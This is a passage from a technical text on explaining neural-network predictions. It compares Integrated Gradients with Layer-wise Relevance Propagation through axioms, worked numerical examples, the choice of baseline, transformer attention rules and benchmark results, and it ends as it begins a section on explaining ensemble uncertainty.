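This property, called completeness, matters most when people use the size of the output and not just the top label, as with a model that sets insurance premiums. If the baseline's output is close to zero, completeness is nearly the same as LRP's conservation.

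The original proof of completeness assumed only that f is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase function meets both conditions and rises from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the integral of the derivative is 0. They prove completeness for functions whose rate of change has an upper limit, which includes ordinary ReLU networks, provided that the function is differentiable at almost every point of the path. The function max(x₁, x₂) fails this last condition for the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, because x₁ = x₂ along the whole path and the function has no partial derivatives at such points. IG is therefore undefined, though software still returns a number by following some convention for ties.

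IG also satisfies Sensitivity (b), which requires that a feature get zero attribution if the function does not depend on it. The derivative with respect to such a feature is zero all along the path, so its attribution is zero. Linearity requires that the attribution of a·f₁ + b·f₂ be a times the attribution of f₁ plus b times the attribution of f₂. IG satisfies this because derivatives and integrals are both linear. For example, if three networks estimate the price of a house, the attribution of their average estimate is the average of their three attributions, as long as all three use the same baseline.

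Symmetry requires two features to get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the function's output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. The straight path from the baseline to the input guarantees this because it keeps the two features equal at every point.

### Cost sharing and the choice of path

Integrating the gradient along any other path from the baseline to the input also gives attributions that add up to f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call these approaches path methods. For f = x₁·x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), Lerma and Lucas show that the two attributions are the areas of the unit square on either side of the path. A straight line gives each feature one half, while a path that bends towards one corner of the square gives one feature a larger attribution than the other.

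IG applies the Aumann–Shapley method, which comes from economics, where it divides the cost of a joint project among its participants. A function gives the total cost of meeting everyone's demands. All demands grow from zero in fixed proportion, and each participant pays their demand times the average marginal cost along the way. In IG, features take the place of participants, and attributions take the place of payments.

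Shapley values belong to the same family. They average the attributions over paths along the edges of the box between the baseline and the input, with one path for each order of adding the features. The results can differ sharply from those of IG. For example, suppose f = min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). On the straight line x₁ is always the smaller value, so only x₁ has a nonzero derivative, and IG gives the attribution (1, 0). Shapley values give each feature one half, because neither changes the output until the other has been added. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that it is "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

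Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give an example that they think favours IG. If f = x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ and both features go from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 2¹⁰¹. Shapley values divide this increase equally, while IG gives 100/101 of it to x₁, in proportion to the exponents. IG's division looks fairer if one counts how often each feature enters the product, but equal shares look reasonable if one considers that the output is zero when either feature is absent.

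There are also practical reasons to prefer IG. Even if the Shapley calculation uses only a sample of the orders, each order takes 10,000 evaluations of the network for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. The calculation also mixes pixels from the input with pixels from the baseline, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that these unfamiliar combinations produce misleading attributions. But the dimmed images that IG uses with a black baseline may also be unfamiliar to the network.

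### How far the axioms single out IG

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, Sensitivity (b), Linearity and completeness, and that IG is the only path method that satisfies Symmetry. Both claims turned out to be false as stated.

They took the first claim from a theorem on cost sharing by the economist Eric Friedman. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, noticed that the theorem depends on assumptions that fail for neural networks. It assumes that a project's cost never falls when somebody demands more, and that nobody's share is negative. But a network's output can fall as a feature increases, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, which permits methods that Friedman's theorem excludes.

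The axioms allow methods whose paths overshoot the input. For example, let f = x₁·x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (0.5, 1), and take the path that raises x₁ to 1, then raises x₂ to 1, then lowers x₁ to 0.5. The resulting attribution is (−0.5, 1), which adds up to the correct total of 0.5, and the method satisfies the other three axioms. Yet x₁ gets a negative share, even though its increase from 0 to 0.5 could only have raised the output.

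Lundstrom and colleagues make the repair by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values, no feature may get a negative attribution. They prove that the methods that satisfy it and the earlier axioms are exactly the weighted averages of path methods along whose paths no feature reverses direction. The proof covers smooth functions and, under some conditions, ReLU networks. IG and Shapley values are both such averages.

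The second claim fails because Symmetry restricts the path only when two features have the same baseline value and the same input value. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight in those cases and curved in others, and it satisfies the axiom. They call the example artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap by requiring affine scale invariance. For example, converting a feature from Fahrenheit to Celsius must not change its attribution, as long as the input, the baseline and the model are all converted. This forces the path to have the same shape between any two endpoints. Among methods that use a single path that doesn't double back, only IG satisfies both this requirement and Symmetry. Gradient × Input violates affine scale invariance because moving the zero of the scale changes the input value that multiplies the gradient.

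Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove that IG is the only method to satisfy several other sets of axioms. One set includes proportionality, which requires attributions from a zero baseline to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the features' sum. For the neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and the input (2, 1), the output is 2. IG divides it into 4/3 and 2/3, while Shapley values divide it into 3/2 and 1/2. Proportionality is natural when the features are sums of money invested in one fund. It is less obviously right for a model's inputs, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit, and they doubt that there is a single best attribution method.

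The repaired theorems are sound, but the disagreement is now about their axioms. The theorems give no reason to prefer IG to Shapley values unless one has a reason to want proportionality or a single path.

### A worked comparison with LRP

The two-neuron network from the previous section shows where IG and LRP part ways, once its second neuron has a bias of −0.5:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5), f = h₁ + 2·h₂.

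For the input (2, 1), h₁ is 3, h₂ is 0.5 and the output is 4. With a baseline of (0, 0), where the output is 0, the path consists of the points (2α, α). The first neuron is active along the whole path and contributes (1, 1) to the gradient. The second neuron's input is α − 0.5, so it becomes active only after the halfway point and then contributes (2, −2). The gradient is (1, 1) on the first half of the path and (3, −1) on the second, which averages to (2, 0). Multiplying this average by the input's distances from the baseline, 2 and 1, gives an IG attribution of (4, 0).

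LRP-0 uses only the activations at the input itself. The first neuron has relevance 3 and passes 2 back to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The second has relevance 1, which LRP-0 divides in proportion to the contributions of 2 from x₁, −1 from x₂ and −0.5 from the bias. These contributions add up to 0.5, so LRP-0 doubles them to 4, −2 and −1 to match the relevance of 1. The attribution is therefore (6, −1), with −1 left on the bias.

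Both explanations sum to 4. IG has no separate term for the bias because the bias delays the point where h₂ switches on, and the feature attributions include that effect. LRP-0 gives x₂ negative relevance because raising x₂ slightly would lower the output. Under IG, x₂ raises the output on the first half of the path and lowers it by the same amount on the second, so its attribution is zero. Neither result is wrong, but a reader would draw different conclusions about x₂ from the two heatmaps alone.

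Without the bias, h₂ is active along the whole path, so the gradient is (3, −1) throughout and IG gives (6, −1), as LRP-0 does. IG, LRP-0 and Gradient × Input give the same result for any ReLU network without biases if the baseline is zero. Scaling the input up or down never switches a neuron on or off in such a network, so the average gradient along the path equals the gradient at the input.

### Approximating the integral

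Real networks have too many neurons for anyone to solve the integral by hand. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate it by computing the gradient at m evenly spaced points and averaging:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) Σ_{k=1..m} ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i

With m = 5, the points in the example lie at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The second neuron is active at three of these five points but on only half of the path. The average gradient is (2.2, −0.2) and the attribution is (4.4, −0.2). The attributions add up to 4.2, which leaves a completeness gap of 0.2.

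Completeness thus provides a check on the calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with f(x) − f(x′) and adding steps if the two are too far apart. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5 percent, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) uses 500 steps for an image classifier.

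The check can miss errors that partly cancel. In the example, the gap of 0.2 is 5 percent of the output, so the result would just pass. But the attribution of x₁ is off by 0.4, or 10 percent, and x₂ has a negative attribution where the correct value is zero. Adding steps does not always reduce the error either. Four steps give the exact answer here but five do not, because the four-step grid includes the point where h₂ switches on (if the derivative of ReLU at zero counts as zero). Repeating the run on the same grid does not reveal the problem, because it gives the same result each time.

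IG is also slower than LRP because it needs a backward pass for every step, while LRP needs only one in total. With 100 steps, explaining all members of a 50-member ensemble takes 5,000 backward passes instead of 50. But IG requires no special rules for any type of layer.

### What its inventors used it for

Sundararajan and colleagues tried IG on two image networks, two text networks and a chemistry network. They compared IG with Gradient × Input by eye on photographs and judged that IG was better at highlighting the distinctive parts of objects. For a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, the attributions concentrated on a few spots that looked like lesions. They were positive around the edges of the lesions and negative inside.

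Other results were easier to act on. One of the text networks sorted questions by the type of answer they call for. Its attributions mostly matched rules a person would write, such as "how many" indicating a number, but the name "charles" also counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question. In a version of the chemistry network, several atoms in a molecule got identical attributions even though they were bonded to different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues investigated and found that the architecture did not fully combine atom features with atom-pair features. This finding is better evidence for IG than the heatmaps, because the researchers could confirm the fault by examining the network's design.

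### What a baseline hides

IG multiplies each feature's average gradient by x_i − x′_i, so a feature that equals its baseline value always gets zero attribution. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore get none, even if they make up the object. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this with a killer whale, whose black parts stay dark in the heatmap. It also describes a medical model that has correctly learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zero, a blood sugar level of zero would get zero attribution, even though it would be fatal.

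Sundararajan and colleagues say that a good baseline should produce a network output close to zero, so that the attributions describe the input alone, and should contain no signal. A near-zero output is not enough, because tiny, carefully designed changes to a photograph of a microscope can produce an image that scores zero for "elephant". Attributions measured from that image would partly reflect the microscope and the changes made to it. For text, they recommend setting all word vectors to zero. This is not a valid input, but training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

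The choice of baseline can change everything about the answer. These are the exact IG attributions for the two-neuron network with the bias, always for the input (2, 1) and its output of 4:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution of x₁ and x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4, 0 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2, 0 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 8/3, −2/3 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 5 | 0, −1 | −1 |

Every row satisfies completeness, even the last, where the feature with the largest attribution in the first row gets zero. Each row is the answer to a different question because it compares the input with a different baseline, and the axioms give no reason to prefer one row to another.

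For images, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* considers several alternatives to a black baseline, each with a drawback. Using the valid image farthest from the input ensures that no pixel gets zero attribution for matching the baseline, but that image contains a lot of information about the input. A blurred copy of the input is an intuitive way to remove information, but pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change under blurring and so get little attribution. Random noise favours no colour, but some of its pixels will match the input by chance and get almost no attribution.

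A simple remedy is to run IG once with a black baseline and once with a white one, then average the results. Lundstrom and colleagues mention a TensorFlow tutorial that does this. This method introduces no randomness, but it needs twice as many gradients, and the choice of two colours is still arbitrary. Blank baselines are also a problem when the output is an uncertainty score, because a blank image may itself make the network uncertain.

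### Averaging over random baselines

Expected Gradients, which Gabriel Erion and colleagues introduced, replaces the single baseline with a distribution D, usually the training data. The attribution is the average of IG over all baselines in D. In practice, a program draws k baselines x′^j at random, draws a random point α^j on the path from each, and computes

EG_i(x) ≈ (1/k) Σ_{j=1..k} (x_i − x′_i^j) · ∂f(x′^j + α^j(x − x′^j))/∂x_i

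GradientSHAP, the version in several software libraries, uses the same kind of estimate and can also add noise to the input. Lundstrom and colleagues show that most of the IG axioms carry over to distributions of baselines. Completeness then means that the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline distribution D.

Suppose D contains only the baselines (0, 0) and (2, 0), with equal probability. The exact answer is the average of the first and last rows of the table, (2, −0.5). Its two values add up to 1.5, which is 4 minus the average baseline output of 2.5. But a single random draw gives (2, 1), (6, −1) or (0, −1), depending on the baseline and on which side of the halfway point α falls. For x₁ these draws have a standard deviation of about 2.4, so even an average of 100 draws would typically be off by about 0.24.

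Averaging over baselines makes the result depend less on one arbitrary choice, but it also makes the method stochastic, so two runs on the same network and input no longer agree exactly. In an ensemble, drawing new baselines for each member would add differences between the explanations that are unrelated to the members' disagreement. As with Shapley values, the randomness comes from the sampling and not from the definition. If the list of baselines is short, one can avoid the randomness by using every baseline on a fixed grid. *FRInGe* (2026), which compares a range of IG variants, samples eight baselines but uses a fixed 16-point integration rule for each, or 128 gradients in total.

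Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, found a case where the sampling is unnecessary. They draw the baselines from the straight line between the original baseline and the input. A gradient at point α then counts only if the drawn baseline lies before α, which happens with probability α under uniform sampling. The average over infinitely many random baselines therefore equals a single IG calculation with each gradient weighted by α. For smooth models, the error of this weighted sum shrinks in proportion to 1/m, compared with only 1/√m for random sampling.

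They also prove that the weighting cuts the variance of the attributions to one third if independent noise disturbs the gradient at each point of the path. A simulation with 1,000 trials confirmed the figure. But the weighting also shrinks the attributions. In a linear model it halves them, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to about 58 percent of its original value, so the noise becomes larger relative to the signal. The weighting helps when the useful gradients are close to the input, but when they are close to the baseline, it removes much of what IG was meant to capture. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the large gradients are close to the baseline, because the classifier's output rises early on the path and then flattens.

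### Noise and newer paths

IG heatmaps are often speckled, with high attributions scattered over irrelevant background. The usual explanation is gradient shattering. Averaging along a path smooths out only some of the erratic changes in the gradient. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that if the gradient changes at a limited rate as the input changes, IG does too, and that this guarantee can fail for networks with ReLU or max functions. For max(x₁, x₂) and a zero baseline, IG attributes the whole output to x₂ at the input (1, 1.01) and to x₁ at (1.01, 1), though the output is 1.01 both times.

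One response is to change the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) reveals the least important features first, judging importance at each step by the size of the gradients. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) fix the path in advance. They use singular value decomposition to split the difference between image and baseline into components, from broad structure to fine detail, and introduce the broad ones first. They argue that a straight path introduces texture and noise at the same rate as the object's shape, and that networks respond erratically to fine detail.

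Kim and colleagues scored ten methods by the network's average confidence as they added pixels in order of attribution, minus its average confidence as they removed pixels in the same order. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet18, Gradient × Input scored 0.10, IG 0.16, the guided path 0.25, a path that gradually removes blur 0.31 and the spectral path 0.34. On photographs of flowers with the same network, the blur path and one other method beat the spectral path, though all three beat IG. The spectral path took about 16 percent longer than IG. In a small trial on text, the spectral path came close to IG only with settings that made the two paths nearly the same.

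These scores come from the kind of test that Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted. Kim and colleagues partly address the objection with a test that retrains the network after removing pixels. The spectral path also did best in that test, but Kim and colleagues accept that a well-designed path does not guarantee a faithful explanation. Still, the gaps between IG and the better paths are large, and no axiom favours the straight line strongly enough to justify dismissing them.

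Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the straight path but share each step's change in output among the features using a softmax of the squared gradients divided by a temperature τ. A high temperature makes the shares almost equal, which prevents a sudden jump in one gradient from dominating. On ResNet101, small random changes to the image altered the IG heatmap by up to 0.69 and the new heatmap by less than 0.0001. Measured relative to the size of the heatmap and of the change to the image, the improvement was still about 28-fold.

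But a method can be stable simply by giving every pixel nearly the same share, and Myana and colleagues warn that less noise does not guarantee faithfulness. In tests that depend only on the ranking of pixels, their method performed about as well as the best existing one. It also violates Sensitivity (b). For f = x₁, with both features going from 0 to 1 and τ at the recommended value of 3, it assigns 0.42 of the output to x₂, even though the function does not depend on x₂.

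Linearity is just as easy to lose. The spectral path depends only on the input and the baseline, so it is the same for every network, and averaging networks still averages their attributions. The guided path depends on each network's own gradients, and the softmax is not linear in them, so neither method preserves linearity. A cleaner heatmap may justify this loss for a single prediction, but the explanations of an ensemble's members would no longer average to the explanation of its mean prediction.

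## Should an explanation depend on how the network is built?

Two networks are equivalent if they produce the same output for every possible input. IG always gives equivalent networks the same attributions, but LRP sometimes gives them different ones, so it violates implementation invariance. Whether this is a fault depends on whether an attribution should describe the function a network computes or the steps it uses to compute it.

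### The case for invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that an attribution assigns credit for an output to the inputs, without reference to the network's internals. They also have a practical concern. If a network has more parameters than it needs, different sets of weights can represent the same function, and training may reach any of them depending on the random starting weights. They argue that the explanation should not depend on which set training reaches. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add that without the axiom, attributions may reflect the architecture as well as the features.

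The argument that LRP must violate the axiom starts from the chain rule. If g affects f through an intermediate quantity h, then

∂f/∂g = (∂f/∂h) · (∂h/∂g),

and the result is the same whatever h is. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, LRP replaces these derivatives with finite differences, for which the chain rule fails in general. Their formula for this failure has only one input and one intermediate quantity, and in that case the rule actually holds, because the change in h cancels. The trouble starts with several inputs. If a and b both rise from zero, the change in a·b belongs to neither of them alone, so a propagation rule has to divide it by some convention. Applying the convention at two successive steps can give a different answer from applying it once to the whole.

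Their counterexample consists of these two networks:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ when x₁ is below 1, but neither is then positive, so both networks output 0. Everywhere else the expressions are equal. For the input (3, 1), both networks output 1, and the methods give these attributions to x₁ and x₂:

| Method | First network | Second network |
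|---|---|---|
| IG, zero baseline | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| LRP-0, biases keep their share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| LRP-0, inputs absorb the biases' share in proportion | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 1.5, −0.25 | 1.6, −0.33 |
| αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Whether LRP violates implementation invariance depends on the propagation rule. LRP-0 satisfies it if the biases keep their share of the relevance, because LRP-0 then equals Gradient × Input. The rules that people prefer in deep networks generally violate it, even if a particular example does not show the violation.

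Rescaling a neuron's weights can change an LRP-ε explanation even when the network's output stays the same. In the earlier two-neuron network without biases, multiplying the incoming weights of the ReLU neuron h₂ by 9 and dividing its outgoing weights by 9 doesn't change the output for any input. But with ε = 1 and the input (2, 1), this rescaling increases the share of its relevance that h₂ passes on from one half to nine tenths.

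### Products and transformers

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem with y = x₁·x₂·x₃, which equals 24 at the input (2, 3, 4). The paper uses a rule that splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. If the network computes (x₁·x₂)·x₃, then x₃ receives 12 and x₁ and x₂ split the other 12, so the attribution is (6, 6, 12). If the network computes x₁·(x₂·x₃), the attribution is (12, 6, 6). Both attributions add up to 24, which illustrates Sarpong and Commey's point that a method can satisfy completeness without implementation invariance. IG with a zero baseline gives 8 to each factor in both cases.

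Products matter because transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, rely on them. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. With these collected in the matrices Q, K and V, the layer computes

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) and O = AV,

where d is the length of a key. The attention weights A determine how much each token's value contributes to the output O at each position.

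Gradient × Input counts a product of two variables twice. If o = a·v, it assigns o to each factor, for a total of 2o. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) finds that attention and layer normalisation, which rescales activations, significantly break conservation in transformers, and it introduces better propagation rules for both. The resulting method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and assigns all of the product's relevance to the values. This restores conservation at the product, but the queries and keys receive no relevance. A token that matters only because it directs attention to another token therefore receives no relevance for doing so.

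AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives half the relevance to A and half to V. It then passes A's half back through the softmax and splits it equally between Q and K. If Z_i are the scores that enter the softmax and R_i is the relevance of attention weight A_i, the softmax rule is

R(Z_i) = Z_i · (R_i − A_i · Σ_j R_j).

The equal splits conserve relevance, but the softmax rule generally doesn't. For two scores of 2 and 0, the attention weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has relevance 1 and the second has none, the first score receives 2 × (1 − 0.88), or about 0.24, and the second receives 0. The other 0.76 is lost, much as a bias absorbs relevance. You et al. describe the AttnLRP rules as locally conservative. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang et al., 2026) more accurately says that AttnLRP relaxes strict conservation between layers.

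DynamicLRP aims to conserve relevance at every elementary operation. *Always Keep Your Promises* reports rules for 47 operations, which covered 99.92 percent of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and sound. But the bracketing problem can arise more often when the steps are smaller. For a sum, the paper suggests dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the terms. Suppose the network computes 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. If it combines 3 and −2 first, the three terms receive 0.6, 0.4 and 1. If it combines −2 and 1 first, they receive 1.5, about 0.33 and about 0.17. In both cases the −2 gets positive relevance even though it lowers the total, as in the counterexample from Bach and colleagues.

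You and colleagues tested how much bracketing matters in a trained network with linear attention, which omits the softmax, so that (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) are equal. Two networks with the same weights but different bracketing classified small images of digits with 85 percent accuracy. IG gave identical explanations for the two networks, while the AttnLRP explanations for one network had a correlation of 0.79 with those for the other.

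They also compared the attributions with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much removing a single feature changes the output. Neither method agreed well with these scores. IG's correlation was −0.37 on both networks, because its attributions don't depend on how the network is built. AttnLRP's was about 0.07 on one network and −0.07 on the other. The standard transformer has a softmax between the two products, which prevents reordering them, and the experiment does not show how large the effect is there.

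### The case for looking inside

Defenders of LRP can reply that two networks with the same outputs may compute them in different ways, and that an explanation should reflect the difference. For example, a network can compute the smaller of two non-negative numbers as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) or as x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). For the input (1, 3), LRP's αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 attributes the whole output to x₁ in the first network and to x₂ in the second. IG with a zero baseline attributes it all to x₁ in both networks.

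The LRP result reflects a real difference between the networks. The first network starts with x₁ and subtracts any excess over x₂, while the second starts with x₂ and subtracts any excess over x₁. Removing the ReLU neuron would therefore make the first network output x₁ and the second output x₂. No method that uses only the function could predict this. Such differences matter to somebody who wants to prune, repair or retrain a network, but not to somebody who only wants to know why the output was 1.

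This reply does not excuse every violation. Programmers choose the order of two matrix multiplications for speed, so that order is not a strategy, and neither is rescaling a neuron's weights. LRP users already remove one such difference in implementation by merging batch normalisation into the neighbouring layer. You and colleagues similarly suggest treating larger attention blocks as single units, but have not developed a method for it. In their three-factor example, a single rule for the whole product could give each factor 8, as IG does.

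The other part of the defence is that gradients are noisy. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) gave the image network VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself. In the worst case, the number of places where a ReLU network's gradient jumps grows exponentially with depth.

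They describe LRP-γ as a smoothed chain rule. If c_k is neuron k's relevance divided by its activation, then

c_j = Σ_k (w_jk + γ·w_jk⁺) · s_k · c_k, with s_k = max(0, z_k) / Σ_j a_j·(w_jk + γ·w_jk⁺),

where the sum in the denominator includes the bias. When γ = 0, s_k is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, which gives the ordinary gradient. When γ is positive, s_k falls gradually to zero as positive and negative contributions approach balance.

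In the two-neuron network without biases, for example, raising x₂ from 1.9 to 2.01 while x₁ stays at 2 switches off the neuron h₂, but the output changes only slightly, from 4.1 to 4.01.

| Method | Attribution at (2, 1.9) | Attribution at (2, 2.01) |
|---|---|---|
| IG, zero baseline | 6, −1.9 | 2, 2.01 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 2.38, 1.72 | 2, 2.01 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 4.1, 0 | 4, 0.01 |

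IG's attribution of x₁ drops by two thirds, while LRP-γ's changes only a little. In networks without biases, integrating from zero gives the same result as using a single gradient. Samek and colleagues see this as a reason not to integrate from zero, and in their experiments they average IG over several random starting points.

Invariant explanations can also change smoothly, as Shapley values do here while depending only on the function. LRP-γ gives smooth explanations with only one backward pass, whereas exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for a network with thousands of inputs.

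### Direct comparisons

Most direct comparisons are versions of pixel flipping. They remove the most relevant features first in one run and the least relevant first in another, and the score is the gap between the two output curves. A higher score is better, and a random ranking scores close to zero.

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, applied this test to networks that classify cells by the activity of their genes. Two of these, versions of Cell2Sentence, grew out of language models, and the third was scGPT, a transformer for gene data. You and colleagues tested BERT, an older language model, on the sentiment of short sentences from the SST dataset and of longer film reviews from IMDB. *Always Keep Your Promises* tested an image transformer. The scores are comparable only within a row:

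| Model | Source | IG | AttnLRP | LRP with fixed attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST | You and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| BERT, IMDB | You and colleagues | −0.72 | 6.36 | 6.75 |
| Cell2Sentence, Pythia-410M | Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| Cell2Sentence, Gemma2-2B | Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | 0.07 | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| scGPT, blood cells | Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | −1.58 | 5.14 | 4.95 |
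| Image transformer | *Always Keep Your Promises* | 0.10 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

LRP scores higher than IG in every row, usually by a wide margin, though IG comes close on the Pythia model. IG's negative scores mean that removing the features it ranked lowest did more damage than removing those it ranked highest. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used this score to choose the LRP rules for each model, which favours LRP, but the weaker of the two LRP variants still scored higher than IG on all three of their models. Choosing between AttnLRP and fixed attention weights made much less difference than choosing between LRP and IG.

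The comparison with leave-one-out scores on BERT gives a similar result for IG but separates the LRP variants more clearly. On SST, the correlation was −0.05 for IG, 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On IMDB, the correlations were 0.00, 0.25 and 0.26, respectively. You et al. attribute AttnLRP's lower scores to its softmax rule, which relies on a local approximation and so can miss the large effect of removing a token. They place the problem mainly in the middle and later layers. The SST results fit this explanation, since skipping the softmax in the last six of twelve layers raised AttnLRP's correlation to 0.55, compared with 0.29 for the first six. The IMDB results fit less well, since skipping it in the last two layers lowered the correlation to 0.20.

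Leave-one-out is itself a doubtful standard. If two words carry the same information, removing either one may not change the prediction, so both can look irrelevant. On IMDB, a ranking by leave-one-out scored 3.14 in the removal test, less than half the score of either version of LRP.

Large language models have had less direct testing. Tan and colleagues studied 60 errors by small Qwen3 models, some with prompts of more than 10,000 tokens, and counted how many top-ranked tokens they had to mask before the model switched from its wrong choice. The average was 1.7 for AttnLRP, 2.0 for CP-LRP and 3.7 for the plain gradient. They did not include IG in this comparison.

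For older image networks the results are more mixed. When Samek and colleagues removed pixels from photographs, the score fell by far the fastest at first with IG but then stalled, while with LRP it fell more steadily. After they removed 10 percent of the pixels using IG, one picture of a dog looked almost intact even though the network had lost most of its confidence. They concluded that IG had found the pixels to which the network was most sensitive without identifying the whole pattern it used. Which result is better depends on whether one wants to find the network's weak points or the object it recognised.

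LRP is much faster than IG. Samek and colleagues measured 204 explanations per second for LRP and 5.8 for IG on VGG-16, and 189 and 8.7 on the deeper ResNet-50, with IG using 25 gradients per explanation. On the image transformer, DynamicLRP produced about 10 explanations per second with 1.6 gigabytes of graphics memory, while IG needed more than the 12 gigabytes available. Computing IG's gradients one at a time should bring its memory use close to the 2.1 gigabytes that Gradient × Input needed, but IG would still be slow.

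### What would settle the dispute

The removal tests are good evidence that LRP ranks features better than ordinary IG in transformers, but they don't show that an explanation should depend on the network's structure. A removal score depends only on the ranking and the function, so a ranking gets the same score on any two networks that compute the same function. If LRP ranks the features differently in each, using the better ranking for both would score at least as well. IG's poor scores may come from noisy gradients or an unsuitable baseline, and IG would still give equivalent networks the same explanation if either were fixed.

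A fairer comparison would give both methods the same amount of compute, choose IG's baseline and LRP's rules on separate data, and remove features by replacing them with IG's baseline values. Most existing comparisons come from researchers who develop or rely on LRP, so it would help if someone without a stake in either method ran the new one. If a smoothed IG matched LRP, the argument that invariance reduces accuracy would lose most of its support.

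To measure the harm from implementation dependence, researchers would need to rewrite large trained networks without changing their outputs, for example by rescaling neurons or merging layers, and record how much the LRP explanations change. The correlation of 0.79 between explanations from equivalent networks comes from one small network without a softmax, though a value that low would be alarming in a medical model. If typical rewrites changed the explanations less than a slight change in the input does, the axiom of implementation invariance would matter little in practice.

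The claim that LRP reveals a network's strategy needs a different test. Researchers could build pairs of networks that compute the same function in known, different ways, like the two that find the smaller of two numbers, and check whether LRP can be used to identify which is which. They could also check whether LRP's attributions predict the effect of removing neurons or retraining the network. They would need to choose the LRP rules in advance, because the αβ-rule distinguishes those two small networks and LRP-0 does not.

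## Explaining each ensemble member and taking the covariance

LRP and IG explain one network at a time. Averaging the explanations of an ensemble's members explains the mean prediction but removes the differences between members, which are the uncertainty. Bley and colleagues (*Pattern Recognition*, 2025) keep these differences by explaining each member separately and then computing the covariance matrix of the explanations, which has one entry for every pair of features. They argue for using pairs because a variance consists of products of predictions, and a product of two predictions depends on combinations of features.

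### From a variance to pairs of features

The derivation starts from the predictive variance, s² = (1/M) Σ (y_m − ȳ)². Multiplying out the squares turns it into a weighted sum of products of predictions:

s² = Σ_{m,m′} b_{mm′} · y_m · y_m′

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of members. The weight b_{mm′} is 1/M − 1/M² when m and m′ are the same member and −1/M² otherwise. With two members, the sum is (y₁² − 2·y₁·y₂ + y₂²)/4. For the three house prices of 230, 260 and 290, the weights are 2/9 and −1/9, and the sum is 600, as before.

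The second step assumes that attribution is linear, so we can explain s² by explaining each product y_m·y_m′ and adding up the results with the weights the products have in s².

The third step is to explain a product. Take two linear models, 2x₁ + x₂ and 4x₁ + x₂. Their product is 8x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 4x₁x₂ + x₂². The first term belongs to x₁ and the last to x₂, but the two in the middle need both features, and neither feature has a better claim to them. Bley and colleagues therefore assign each term to a pair of features. Writing E(y_m; x) for the explanation of member m, their rule is

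E(y_m·y_m′; xxᵀ) = E(y_m; x) ⊗ E(y_m′; x).

The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product, which multiplies every entry of the first list by every entry of the second. At the input (1, 1), the explanations of the two models are (2, 1) and (4, 1). Their outer product has the rows (8, 2) and (4, 1), whose entries are the four terms of the multiplied-out product.

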